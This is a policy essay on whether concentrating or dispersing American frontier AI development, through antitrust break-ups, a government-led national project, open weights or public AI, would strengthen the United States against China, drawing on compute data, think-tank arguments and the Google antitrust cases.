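# Concentrating or dispersing American frontier AI in the competition with China

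## What it would mean to concentrate or disperse American AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a handful of rival private companies develop it, and politicians, executives and policy analysts disagree over whether this arrangement strengthens or weakens the country against China. Some want the government not to break up the largest technology firms, or even to protect one as a national champion, a dominant domestic firm that the state shields because officials believe the country's competitive strength depends on it. Others want a single national project, led by the government, that would take over or absorb the private efforts. Opponents of these proposals think that rivalry among several developers keeps the country ahead.

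In this dispute, concentration means that fewer organizations have the chips, researchers and models of frontier AI, whether through a merger, market dominance or a government order. Dispersal means that more organizations have them. Critics of dispersal tend to call it fragmentation and apply the word to policies that have little in common, so two people can disagree about fragmentation while discussing different policies.

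### What goes into a frontier model

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data (text, computer code, images, and tasks whose answers a program can check) and adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but still needs chips to run it.

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains the conversion used by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this measure, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips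 count as about 2.3 million H100s. The measure uses the chips' specified peak performance, and real performance can fall short of it.

AI developers use compute for final training runs, research experiments, and inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference for around a billion users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. If OpenAI is typical, a government that pooled the developers' chips would mostly be pooling capacity for experiments and for serving customers.

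Researchers matter because they produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. They take much of this know-how with them when they move. In 2025 Meta hired aggressively to catch up with the frontier developers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts $15 billion that Meta spent to hire the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company.

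Dispersing compute takes it away from somebody, because two developers can't use the same chip at the same time. Model weights are a file, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the owner's copy intact, but the copy may also end up in China. Even if a developer guards its weights, a rival can copy some of its model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers.

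### Who develops frontier AI, and on whose chips

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier AI. Epoch AI names five American ones as having the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm that the rocket company SpaceX gained by buying xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have their own laboratories, but Epoch AI appears to consider these a second tier, much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

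Most of the chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that own a very large number of data centers. The American hyperscalers are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their combined share of the world's AI compute at over 70% and that of Chinese companies at about 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

| Developer | Corporate position | Main sources of compute |
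| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Separate company | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with further contracts with Amazon and TensorWave |
| Anthropic | Separate company, on the stock market since November 2026 | Rents mainly from Amazon and Google; added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026; also has a contract with Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google | Google's own fleet |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of Meta | Meta's own fleet, plus deals to rent from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
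| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX's own data centers, which also serve Anthropic and Google as paying customers |

The arrangements change quickly. OpenAI's contract with the cloud company TensorWave, for 457 megawatts of capacity on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, dates only from November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Anthropic listed its shares that same month at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Its planned compute spending, disclosed in the filing for that listing, includes data centers of its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

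American frontier AI has five developers, but its compute contracts make it look less dispersed. The ledger behind AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) shows most of the money in signed contracts going to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and Amazon supplies both big buyers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The totals are rough because the stock-news site made its own count, taking contracts at face value and including optional amounts. In April 2026 Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

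Some of the companies that rent computing capacity to AI developers also compete with those developers or own shares in them. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through DeepMind. Before the listing, Google also held roughly 14% of Anthropic's shares, according to Fortune (2026). In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says it is training its next model, Grok 5, at the Colossus II data center while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at a sister site. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either party may end it on 90 days' notice. A count of developers therefore overstates how many could keep operating if a rival stopped renting them capacity. A policy can also disperse the industry at one level, such as by adding developers, without changing who owns the chips.

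### Four policies that go by the name of fragmentation

Breaking up large technology firms under antitrust law is the oldest of the four policies. A court might separate Google's cloud business from its search business. This would change who decides where the chips go, but not necessarily the number of frontier developers. DeepMind now shares Google's chips with search, advertising and outside cloud customers, and after a split it might have to rent capacity as Anthropic does. A court could also order Google or Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic. The debate over whether break-ups would help China is about this policy, and the main historical evidence in that debate is the record of earlier break-ups in other industries.

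Dispersing AI can also mean spreading compute and talent across many developers, the opposite of pooling them. Supporters of a single national project and supporters of several private developers disagree about whether to pool these resources, including whether pooling would speed up research and whether one project would be harder to steal from than five companies. Public efforts to spread compute more widely are small. The National AI Research Resource, a public-private program that gives university researchers access to computing, supported more than 600 projects in a two-year pilot. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, cite an estimate that private companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the program. At that ratio, the program can hardly be depriving frontier developers of resources.

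Pooling also comes in degrees. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private companies to serve national defense needs, and people often cite it as the tool for a government takeover. Frazier and Rozenshtein want to use a much milder part of it, Section 708, which allows the President to arrange voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first consult the head of the Federal Trade Commission and find that the same purpose could not be achieved with fewer anticompetitive effects. Under such an agreement, rival developers could share what they know about dangerous capabilities, or agree on when to hold a model back, while keeping their chips, staff and model weights separate. Whether this counts as concentration depends on the definition, since the companies would make some decisions jointly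 but remain separately owned.

Releasing open weights disperses models but not chips. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, including the Chinese military. American developers only partly control how far models spread this way, because developers elsewhere release open weights too. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models from any country about four months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October result for cyber capabilities alone, where the gap was six to seven months and the top open-weight model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap is widening. Open weights bear mostly on the dispute over whether the best model or the widest use decides the contest. They also bear on theft, since a developer that publishes its weights has little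 left to steal except its methods.

Cutting one developer off from government or customers differs from the other policies because it changes neither who holds the chips nor how many developers there are. The government may stop buying from a developer or forbid its contractors to do so, or the developer may refuse to supply some uses. The country has as much frontier AI as before, but part of it no longer serves the state. The dispute over what happens when the government loses or bars a supplier concerns only this policy, and arguments about the efficiency of large firms are mostly irrelevant to it.

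Someone can favor one of these policies and oppose another without contradiction. For example, a person who wants Google broken up may still think that releasing frontier weights is reckless.

### Four kinds of national advantage

"Ahead of China" is just as loose. Its simplest meaning is that the best American model can do things that no Chinese model can yet do. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, describes the hope behind such a lead as "breakaway tech dominance", a lead so large that it gives a country general power over its rival. Drexel doubts that either country will gain a lead that large, because Chinese developers tend to trail by only months.

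Military use is a separate matter, which depends on whether the armed forces and intelligence services have good models, have them on terms they can accept, and trust them enough to use them. Even if a country has the best model in the world, its army may not be allowed to use it.

Economy-wide use is part of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, a government and a military. (Military use is also part of diffusion, but it is worth treating separately because it depends on a single buyer with unusual demands.) Frazier and Rozenshtein define AI dominance as developing and deploying the most capable models faster and more widely than adversaries. This definition combines the lead with diffusion, which is reasonable as a goal but is no guide when the two conflict. Drexel adds that a country's values may travel with the systems it exports. This also counts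 as diffusion here, since the values reach only people who use the systems.

Resilience is the capacity that remains when something fails, such as when a data center goes down, a thief takes the weights, a developer goes bankrupt, or a supplier gives its 90 days' notice. Anthropic says its mix of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips gives customers "greater resilience." The company is promoting its own product, but the reasoning is sound within limits, and it applies equally to a country with several developers.

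A policy can strengthen one of these advantages while weakening another. Suppose that in 2025 the government had ordered OpenAI to put all of its compute into research and development. About half was already used that way, so research capacity would have roughly doubled, and the American lead in the best models might have grown. But about a billion people would have lost access to the product, and OpenAI would have lost most of the revenue that helps pay for chips. No one has proposed anything this extreme, but any plan that takes chips from customers to speed up research involves a similar tradeoff. Whether it is worthwhile depends on which advantage matters most against China.

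### How the dispute moved

From about 2019, the argument was over antitrust and whether breaking up the largest American technology companies would leave their Chinese competitors stronger. AI was only one of several technologies at stake. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a national project to build advanced AI, and attention shifted from the size of firms to who should run frontier development. By 2026, the federal government was intervening directly with individual developers, which raised the question of what it can demand from a private supplier and what it loses if the relationship breaks down. In May of that year, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that an administration that had favored limited intervention was becoming interested in examining frontier models, though they found its signals inconsistent. The antitrust question remains, and it has become harder because several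 of the companies that critics wanted to break up in 2019 now own the data centers on which frontier developers depend.

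## Would breaking up the largest technology firms help China?

Around 2019, American politicians and scholars proposed breaking up the largest technology firms. Some wanted to undo mergers, such as Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Others wanted to stop companies like Amazon from competing with the businesses that depend on their platforms. The firms' executives replied that breakups would help China, as Sitaraman recounts in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020). Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned that Chinese companies would become dominant, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, pointed to the technological competition with China. Even Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the large firms, worried that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent might take their place.

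A break-up could help China in two ways. The American firms might do less research, which could let Chinese developers catch up. Or they might lose foreign customers to Chinese firms, even if their technology stays just as good.

### The case for keeping the firms whole

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bases its case against a break-up on the cost of research. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand or a billion people use it, so a company with more customers pays less per customer. It can also survive some failures, so it can attempt projects that might bankrupt a smaller company. According to ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security*, the five largest American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China. ITIF accepts that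 many small firms might together spend a similar amount and file more patents, but doubts that they could pool the money well enough to pay for a few enormous projects, such as frontier models or quantum computers. It also thinks the large firms already compete hard with each other, for example in cloud computing, so it sees no lack of competition that would justify losing their scale.

Robert Atkinson of ITIF argues in *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* that the federal debt rules out subsidies like those China gives its companies, so American firms will have to pay for most of the research themselves. In 2021, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. Atkinson calls many start-ups "sitting ducks for Chinese technology predation" because they lack scale and substantial funds. He also believes that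 past antitrust actions against firms such as AT&T mostly benefited foreign competitors.

But with a margin this large, the American firms could be much smaller and still outspend their Chinese rivals. Dakota Foster and Zachary Arnold made a similar point in *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated that a company with a quarter of Alphabet's research budget would still outspend 77 of the 100 firms that devote the largest share of their expenses to research.

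Compute is a better measure here than research budgets, which cover much more than AI. The five American hyperscalers own an average of at least 14% of the world's AI compute each, so half of an average one would still own more than the roughly 5% that all Chinese companies hold together. The five differ widely in how much they own, though, and smuggled chips would narrow the gap. A break-up could still do harm, because half the compute might not train as good a model, but the pieces seem unlikely to be too small to compete with a Chinese rival.

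One of ITIF's examples also fits its conclusion badly. To show how much money frontier AI needs, ITIF cites a joint plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in data centers and energy. None of the three is among Atkinson's five. The example is good evidence that frontier AI needs scale, but the scale came from a contract between separate companies rather than from a single owner.

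Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes a more qualified case in *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019). He argues that size has direct military and intelligence value. When the Pentagon planned a global cloud called JEDI, it found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, because few companies could pay for a worldwide network of hardened data centers. Size also helps intelligence agencies, which can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to compel American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, because popular services attract users worldwide, including hostile ones. Bateman expects that smaller successors would lose some of these users to companies like Alibaba, which can ignore the act, and that each successor would see less of what its users do.

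Bateman also lists ways the firms have harmed national security, including Google's research center in China and social media algorithms that spread extremist content. He therefore doesn't reject break-ups altogether. He wants courts to distinguish size from illegal conduct and to design remedies that protect national security. He also thinks federal authorities should stay in charge of the cases and Congress should hear from security experts about the possible consequences.

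The cloud example depends on how a court divides the company. Separating Amazon's retail business from Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, would keep the data centers together. Foster and Arnold note that the cloud business alone had about as much revenue in 2018 as all of Raytheon, a large defense contractor. Bateman's point about intelligence is harder to answer, because splitting up a social network would divide its data. But that point concerns surveillance and has little bearing on who develops the best models.

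### The case that dominance weakens the country

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the national-security argument against break-ups is backwards, partly because of the large firms' business in China. When he wrote in 2020, Google had announced an AI center in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple was making its phones in China. Under the Chinese doctrine of civil-military fusion, private companies must share technology with the armed forces, so American firms that work with Chinese partners probably help the Chinese military too. Beijing can also pressure these firms by threatening their sales and supply chains.

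Sitaraman connects this to firm size. If a few giants dominate an industry and all of them want access to China, Beijing has leverage over most of the industry. If there are many firms, some will probably stay out of China, and the firms' lobbyists in Washington will disagree with each other. Sitaraman dismisses the opposite argument, that monopoly profits would free a firm from needing the Chinese market while thin margins would force small firms into it, because the giants have been eager to do business in China.

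That reply is weak. The giants' eagerness shows that monopoly profits didn't keep them out of China, but it is little evidence of what their successors would do. If a court separated Apple's app store from its phone business, the phone business would still depend on Chinese factories. Export controls and investment rules could also limit what firms do in China without changing their size, although Sitaraman doubts that narrow rules would be enough.

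Sitaraman's argument about innovation is stronger. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a dominant firm gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product may replace something the firm already sells. A dominant firm can also buy a possible rival before anyone finds out what it would have become, as Facebook did with Instagram. Sitaraman expects competition combined with public research funding to produce more innovation. He answers the objection that AI is too expensive for smaller firms by arguing that the companies created by a breakup would still be large, and that the government could pay for more research.

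The second half of that reply conflicts with Atkinson's claim that the government can't afford it. Both men agree that somebody has to pay for expensive research, and they mainly disagree about whether public money could replace monopoly profits. Neither says much about private investors, who have since put enormous sums into AI developers that have no monopoly profits to rely on.

General studies of firm size don't show whether breaking up the largest technology firms would help China. In the research that Foster and Arnold review, some studies find that small firms produce more patents and citations per dollar, while others find that large firms do more research relative to their size and produce better innovations. Much of this work is old, and it rarely compares the largest firms with the still very large firms that a break-up would create. Tech Policy Press' *AI Monopolies Are Coming.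 Now's the Time to Stop Them* suggests that some disruptive advances might have come from the United States instead of China if a few rich incumbents hadn't dominated American AI. That is possible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without their dominance.

Sitaraman also fears that the Pentagon will become as dependent on a few technology firms as it already is on a few weapons makers. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 67% of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition. A lone supplier can raise its prices, and the government has no alternative if that supplier fails. Former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff said that a "single-source national champion" created an unacceptable risk.

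This is a good reason to want several suppliers, but many break-ups wouldn't add any. Separating YouTube from Google wouldn't create a new supplier of frontier AI. Even separating DeepMind would only give an existing developer a new owner. To give the Pentagon more choice, a court would have to create companies that compete in the same business, for example by splitting one cloud provider in two.

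Michael Ellis and Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reach similar conclusions. Their paper, *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (2022), defends two bills that would have stopped large platforms from favoring their own products and opened phones to competing app stores. It denies that American companies can be national champions in the Chinese sense. The Chinese Communist Party directs and subsidizes its champions, while the American government has no such control. In 2018, for instance, Google refused to continue its work on Project Maven, which used AI to recognize images for the Pentagon.

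Ellis and Frederick expect the important innovations to come from new companies, such as the defense firms Anduril and Shield AI. These firms show that newcomers can win military contracts, but they mostly build drones and other military systems, so they aren't substitutes for a laboratory that trains frontier models. SpaceX, also on the Heritage list, became a frontier developer only by buying one. Ellis and Frederick also warned that Google's research would probably serve commercial interests like search, but Google DeepMind is now one of the five American frontier developers.

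Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, shared their confidence in competition. In a 2021 speech, he said American technology leadership had to be "built on competition, not on concentration" (quoted in Laskai and Foster, 2024). Like Sitaraman, he also wanted public money, and he called in the same speech for a major reinvestment in research and development (Sullivan, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). Laskai and Foster take a middle position. They think large firms give the government useful scale and influence abroad, but that unaccountable private power damages the economy and democracy over time.

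### Publicly owned AI as an alternative

The government could also build some AI capacity of its own to avoid depending on the largest technology firms. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes that the government own data centers, train models and hire its own AI experts. The proposal differs from a single national project because private companies would continue to develop AI alongside the government.

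Sitaraman and Pascal want this capacity for several reasons:

- The government could keep working if a private supplier withheld its services.
- Public researchers could study safety and other problems that bring in little profit.
- Officials with technical experience would be better at judging what contractors offer.
- If contractors charged too much, agencies could do the work themselves.

The paper also proposes rules for private companies, modeled on the regulation of railroads and other utilities. Chip makers and cloud providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms. The government could also forbid a company to operate at several levels of the industry, as earlier laws stopped railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. This rule would affect Google most, because it designs chips, rents out computing capacity and develops frontier models.

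Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputing for the government and now works in AI infrastructure, wrote a long and irritated response, *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main objection is that he doubts the government could hire the people it would need.

The leading AI laboratories pay far more than the government can, and Lockwood thinks slow decision-making would drive away ambitious researchers even if the government paid better. He adds that a budget dispute in Congress could leave expensive chips idle for weeks. He would rather the government worked with industry, as the Department of Energy does when it buys supercomputers for its national laboratories.

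The sums involved support him. Sitaraman and Pascal doubt that the $455 million the President requested for a Department of Energy AI program is enough. Anthropic now pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so the whole request would cover about 11 days of those payments. With funding anywhere near this level, public AI couldn't replace the research of a large technology firm, but it could still employ staff to test models and check contractors' claims.

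Lockwood is less convincing about dependence on the largest technology firms. He objects that AI is fiercely competitive, which is true of AI developers, but Sitaraman and Pascal also worry about chips and cloud computing. Lockwood names Anthropic as a lab without ties to a cloud provider, but it now depends on Amazon and Google for most of its compute.

### What the Pentagon could gain or lose

Foster and Arnold ask how a break-up would affect the Pentagon's access to AI, without taking a side on whether it should happen. They consider whether companies would innovate, whether the Pentagon could acquire the results, and whether anyone could keep those results from adversaries.

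| Effect on | Risk from a break-up | Possible benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation | Each firm has less data, compute and research money | More start-ups survive, and fewer dominant firms have a reason to suppress new products |
| Acquisition | Smaller firms may struggle with the Pentagon's slow and costly contracting | Some firms specialize in defense, and smaller firms have fewer foreign ties |
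| Containment | Smaller firms may spend less on cybersecurity and vet their partners less carefully | Each firm has fewer points of attack, and defense specialists may avoid foreign partners |

A breakup would help military acquisition by giving the Pentagon more bargaining power. In 2016, Amazon and Microsoft each earned less than 1% of their revenue from Pentagon contracts, so neither had much reason to design products around military needs. Palantir, a data analysis company, earned about half its revenue from government contracts, so it had to consider what the Pentagon wanted.

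But Foster and Arnold point out that the pieces of a broken-up giant would still be large. That reduces the risks in the table, since a separate YouTube could afford good cybersecurity and lawyers who understand federal contracts. It also reduces some of the benefits, because YouTube would have billions of dollars in commercial revenue and no more need for the Pentagon than Google has now. The defense specialists would have to come from start-ups that grow once the giants stop buying or copying them, which is a much less direct effect of a breakup.

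Foster and Arnold also suggest remedies that don't involve breaking companies up. Regulators could make firms share data, or require the leading cloud providers to sell compute at cost to smaller companies. CSET has since supported competition more openly. Corrigan (2025) writes in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that long-term American leadership in AI requires a diversified and competitive market.

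### The national-security argument in the Google case

National security has stopped antitrust cases before. During the Second World War, the Justice Department dropped or postponed cases against companies including Standard Oil and General Electric, according to Laskai and Foster. Two weeks after September 11, 2001, a judge cited the attacks when she ordered the government and Microsoft to settle. But the national security argument only delayed United Fruit's break-up, and it didn't persuade antitrust enforcers when IBM made it.

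The argument came up again in the Google search case. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and possibly its Android operating system later. In March 2025, before the hearing on remedies, Google said publicly that the government's proposals would harm the American economy and national security.

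In September 2025, Mehta refused to order either sale, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) reports. He banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and some other products, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

The reported reasons Google avoided a break-up had little to do with China. Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* reports that the proposed sales went beyond the conduct the judge had found illegal, which mainly concerned distribution agreements. The law firm DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) adds that generative AI played a key part in Google's favour, because it had begun to threaten the company's dominance. This is almost the reverse of the national-champion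 argument, since Atkinson wants to protect the giants because he thinks smaller firms are weak. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that a court accepted Google's national-security argument.

Opponents of break-ups still welcomed the result. ITIF's *Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025) predicted that courts probably would not break up Google's advertising business or Meta either. Gene Kimmelman, a former Justice Department adviser quoted by the ABA Journal, called the remedy "disappointingly weak" and feared it would help Google become more powerful in AI.

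ITIF's prediction has held up so far. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, even though she had found that Google monopolized it illegally (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies. Amazon and Apple still face trials.

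The search case is on appeal. In July 2026 the government asked an appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and overturn the part of the remedy that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9. They are also arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order.

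Remedies that stop short of a break-up can raise security questions too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that orders to share data or make products work together may have unintended consequences. The risk from data sharing depends largely on which companies count as qualified competitors and how well they protect the data.

### Would the damage reach the AI laboratory?

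Atkinson's argument needs a further step, because a break-up that hurts a company's search or retail business helps Chinese AI developers only if it also hurts the company's AI work. This could happen because the business pays for the company's AI laboratory, shares chips with it, or supplies it with data and users.

Selling Chrome would have taken away one of the ways people reach Google's search engine. Google might have earned less from advertising and cut its AI budget, but it would have kept its data centers and researchers. Ending the revenue-sharing payments now under appeal could even give Google more money to spend on AI, if it had to stop paying Apple and most people kept using its search engine anyway.

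Amazon's retail and cloud businesses would also be fairly easy to separate, in theory. The data centers that serve Anthropic and OpenAI would stay with the cloud business, which would keep its customers but lose any financial support from retail.

ITIF's worry is most convincing for a breakup that separates Google's search business from its cloud. If DeepMind stayed with search, it might have to rent its chips, and if it went with the cloud, it would lose the advertising profits. Either way, Google's engineers would spend months or years dividing systems they built to work together, and DeepMind could fall behind in the meantime.

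Meta is an intermediate case. Selling Instagram would remove part of the advertising revenue that supports its laboratory. Sitaraman answers that Facebook would still have billions of users. That is true, but a company with enough money to survive may not have enough to stay at the frontier.

Whether a break-up would harm American AI depends a lot on the particular break-up. The $150 billion that ITIF cites for the five firms isn't enough to judge this, because the figure doesn't show how much of the money goes to AI or which part of each company earns it.

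### What OpenAI and Anthropic show

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that companies other than the technology giants can compete. Both became frontier developers without owning a search engine, a social network or a chain of warehouses. They raised money from investors and sold access to their models. Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion, is not an easy target for competitors.

But OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on the giants' compute as they grew. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could build huge data centers partly because they already had large and profitable businesses. A defender of the giants can therefore argue that OpenAI and Anthropic prove the value of scale, since somebody had to own the chips. This argument seems right to me, but incomplete.

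The owner doesn't necessarily have to be one of today's largest technology firms, and a cloud provider may not need its own search engine or frontier laboratory.

Investors also seem willing to fund very large data centers run by newer suppliers of compute, such as CoreWeave, TensorWave and SpaceX. It isn't yet clear that these companies could replace the traditional hyperscalers, which still receive most of the money in signed contracts.

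Start-ups that rent compute from Amazon, Microsoft and Google help to fund their rivals. In 2020 Foster and Arnold worried that these rivals might raise prices until the start-ups couldn't afford to continue. That hasn't happened to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the conflict of interest remains wherever a cloud provider also develops models. A break-up that separated clouds from laboratories could protect independent developers, because their suppliers would no longer gain from their failure. But it might weaken DeepMind by separating it from Google's cloud. Whether the United States gained overall would depend on how much each developer contributes to the American lead and how long the disruption lasted.

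Antitrust cases also move slowly compared with AI development. The Justice Department filed the search case in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The court ordered remedies five years later, and the appeal is still pending. If the government sued a hyperscaler today and the case moved at the same speed, the first remedy would arrive in about 2031. Chinese developers are only months behind, so a lot could change before a break-up helped or hurt the United States.

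## The case for a single national project

Some people think the United States should bring its rival frontier developers together under the government, much as the Manhattan Project did with physicists and industrial companies to build the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

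### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts from military power. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, because AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up. A country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and could develop decades' worth of military technology in a few years.

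Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces. If AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

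Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, but the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while a superintelligence would have only designs. He expects robot factories to close much of this gap, and he suggests that superhuman hacking could disable an enemy without any new factories. Either is possible, but until one of them happens, a lead in models doesn't become a lead in weapons.

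Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't protect frontier AI. He describes their security as little better than an ordinary start-up's, and thinks a determined Chinese intelligence service could take both their model weights and their research methods. The government can vet staff, guard data centers and imprison people who leak secrets. He also argues that if strict security slows research by 10%, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals, even though the country would be better off if they all adopted it.

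This is a good reason for an outside authority to set the rules, but the authority could impose the same rules on five companies without merging them. A merger wouldn't fix the underlying weaknesses either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory executives and former government hackers. It found severe security problems that the country has to solve whether or not it launches a national project.

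Aschenbrenner gives much less support for his claim about compute. In the central chapter, *IV. The Project*, he wants to gather the best scientists and "use every GPU we can find" (the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). A merged laboratory would have more chips than any developer has now, but he doesn't estimate how much faster it would make progress. He says more about caution, arguing that a country that is ahead could use part of its lead for safety research, whereas rival companies would have to agree to slow down together, and each has a commercial reason not to.

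Aschenbrenner's last reason is that he doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control what he considers the most powerful weapon ever made. He points out that special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days. He thinks American courts, laws and military traditions, which have lasted for centuries, offer the only proven chain of command.

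Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, examines the nuclear chain of command, in which the American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility, which she applies to the heads of AI companies. The warning also applies to a national project, which might only replace a chief executive with a president.

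The best reply is that voters can remove a president and Congress can decide in advance who must approve which decisions. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and he also relies on generals to refuse illegal orders. But he expects the project to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data while the situation changes every week, and courts and congressional committees rarely work at that speed.

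Gibbons also argues that nuclear weapons and AI do harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon does its damage within an hour of a president launching it, while a model released by a company does damage later, if other people misuse it. Nuclear policy has no equivalent of releasing a powerful tool to the public. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses can follow once the dangerous period is over, as Boeing built bombers for the military before it built the 707 airliner. But civilians are already using frontier AI, and a project that kept its best models secret would have to replace the revenue from civilian use.

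Aschenbrenner calls his trust in old institutions Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted radical change. Dubach (2026) replies in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that a real follower of Burke would prefer slower state involvement and more private firms working in parallel. That objection seems fair, because a merged AI laboratory under emergency command would be a new institution, even though the Constitution is old.

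### How the forecasts have held up

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast of what the government will do, whether or not people like it. He gave dates, so readers can check the forecast.

| Forecast in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models outperform people with PhDs at problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | Came true |
| Models gain a lot by working on hard problems for longer | Came true within months, with OpenAI's o1 |
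| Electric power limits the construction of American data centers | Came true |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind schedule in March 2026, at $60 billion |
| Open-weight models lag a couple of years behind | Wrong, since the gap in June 2026 was about four months |
| Key American breakthroughs leak to China by mid-2026 | No public evidence settles it |
| Laboratories merge, Congress provides trillions and democracies form a coalition | None of these has happened, but the deadline is 2027 or 2028 |

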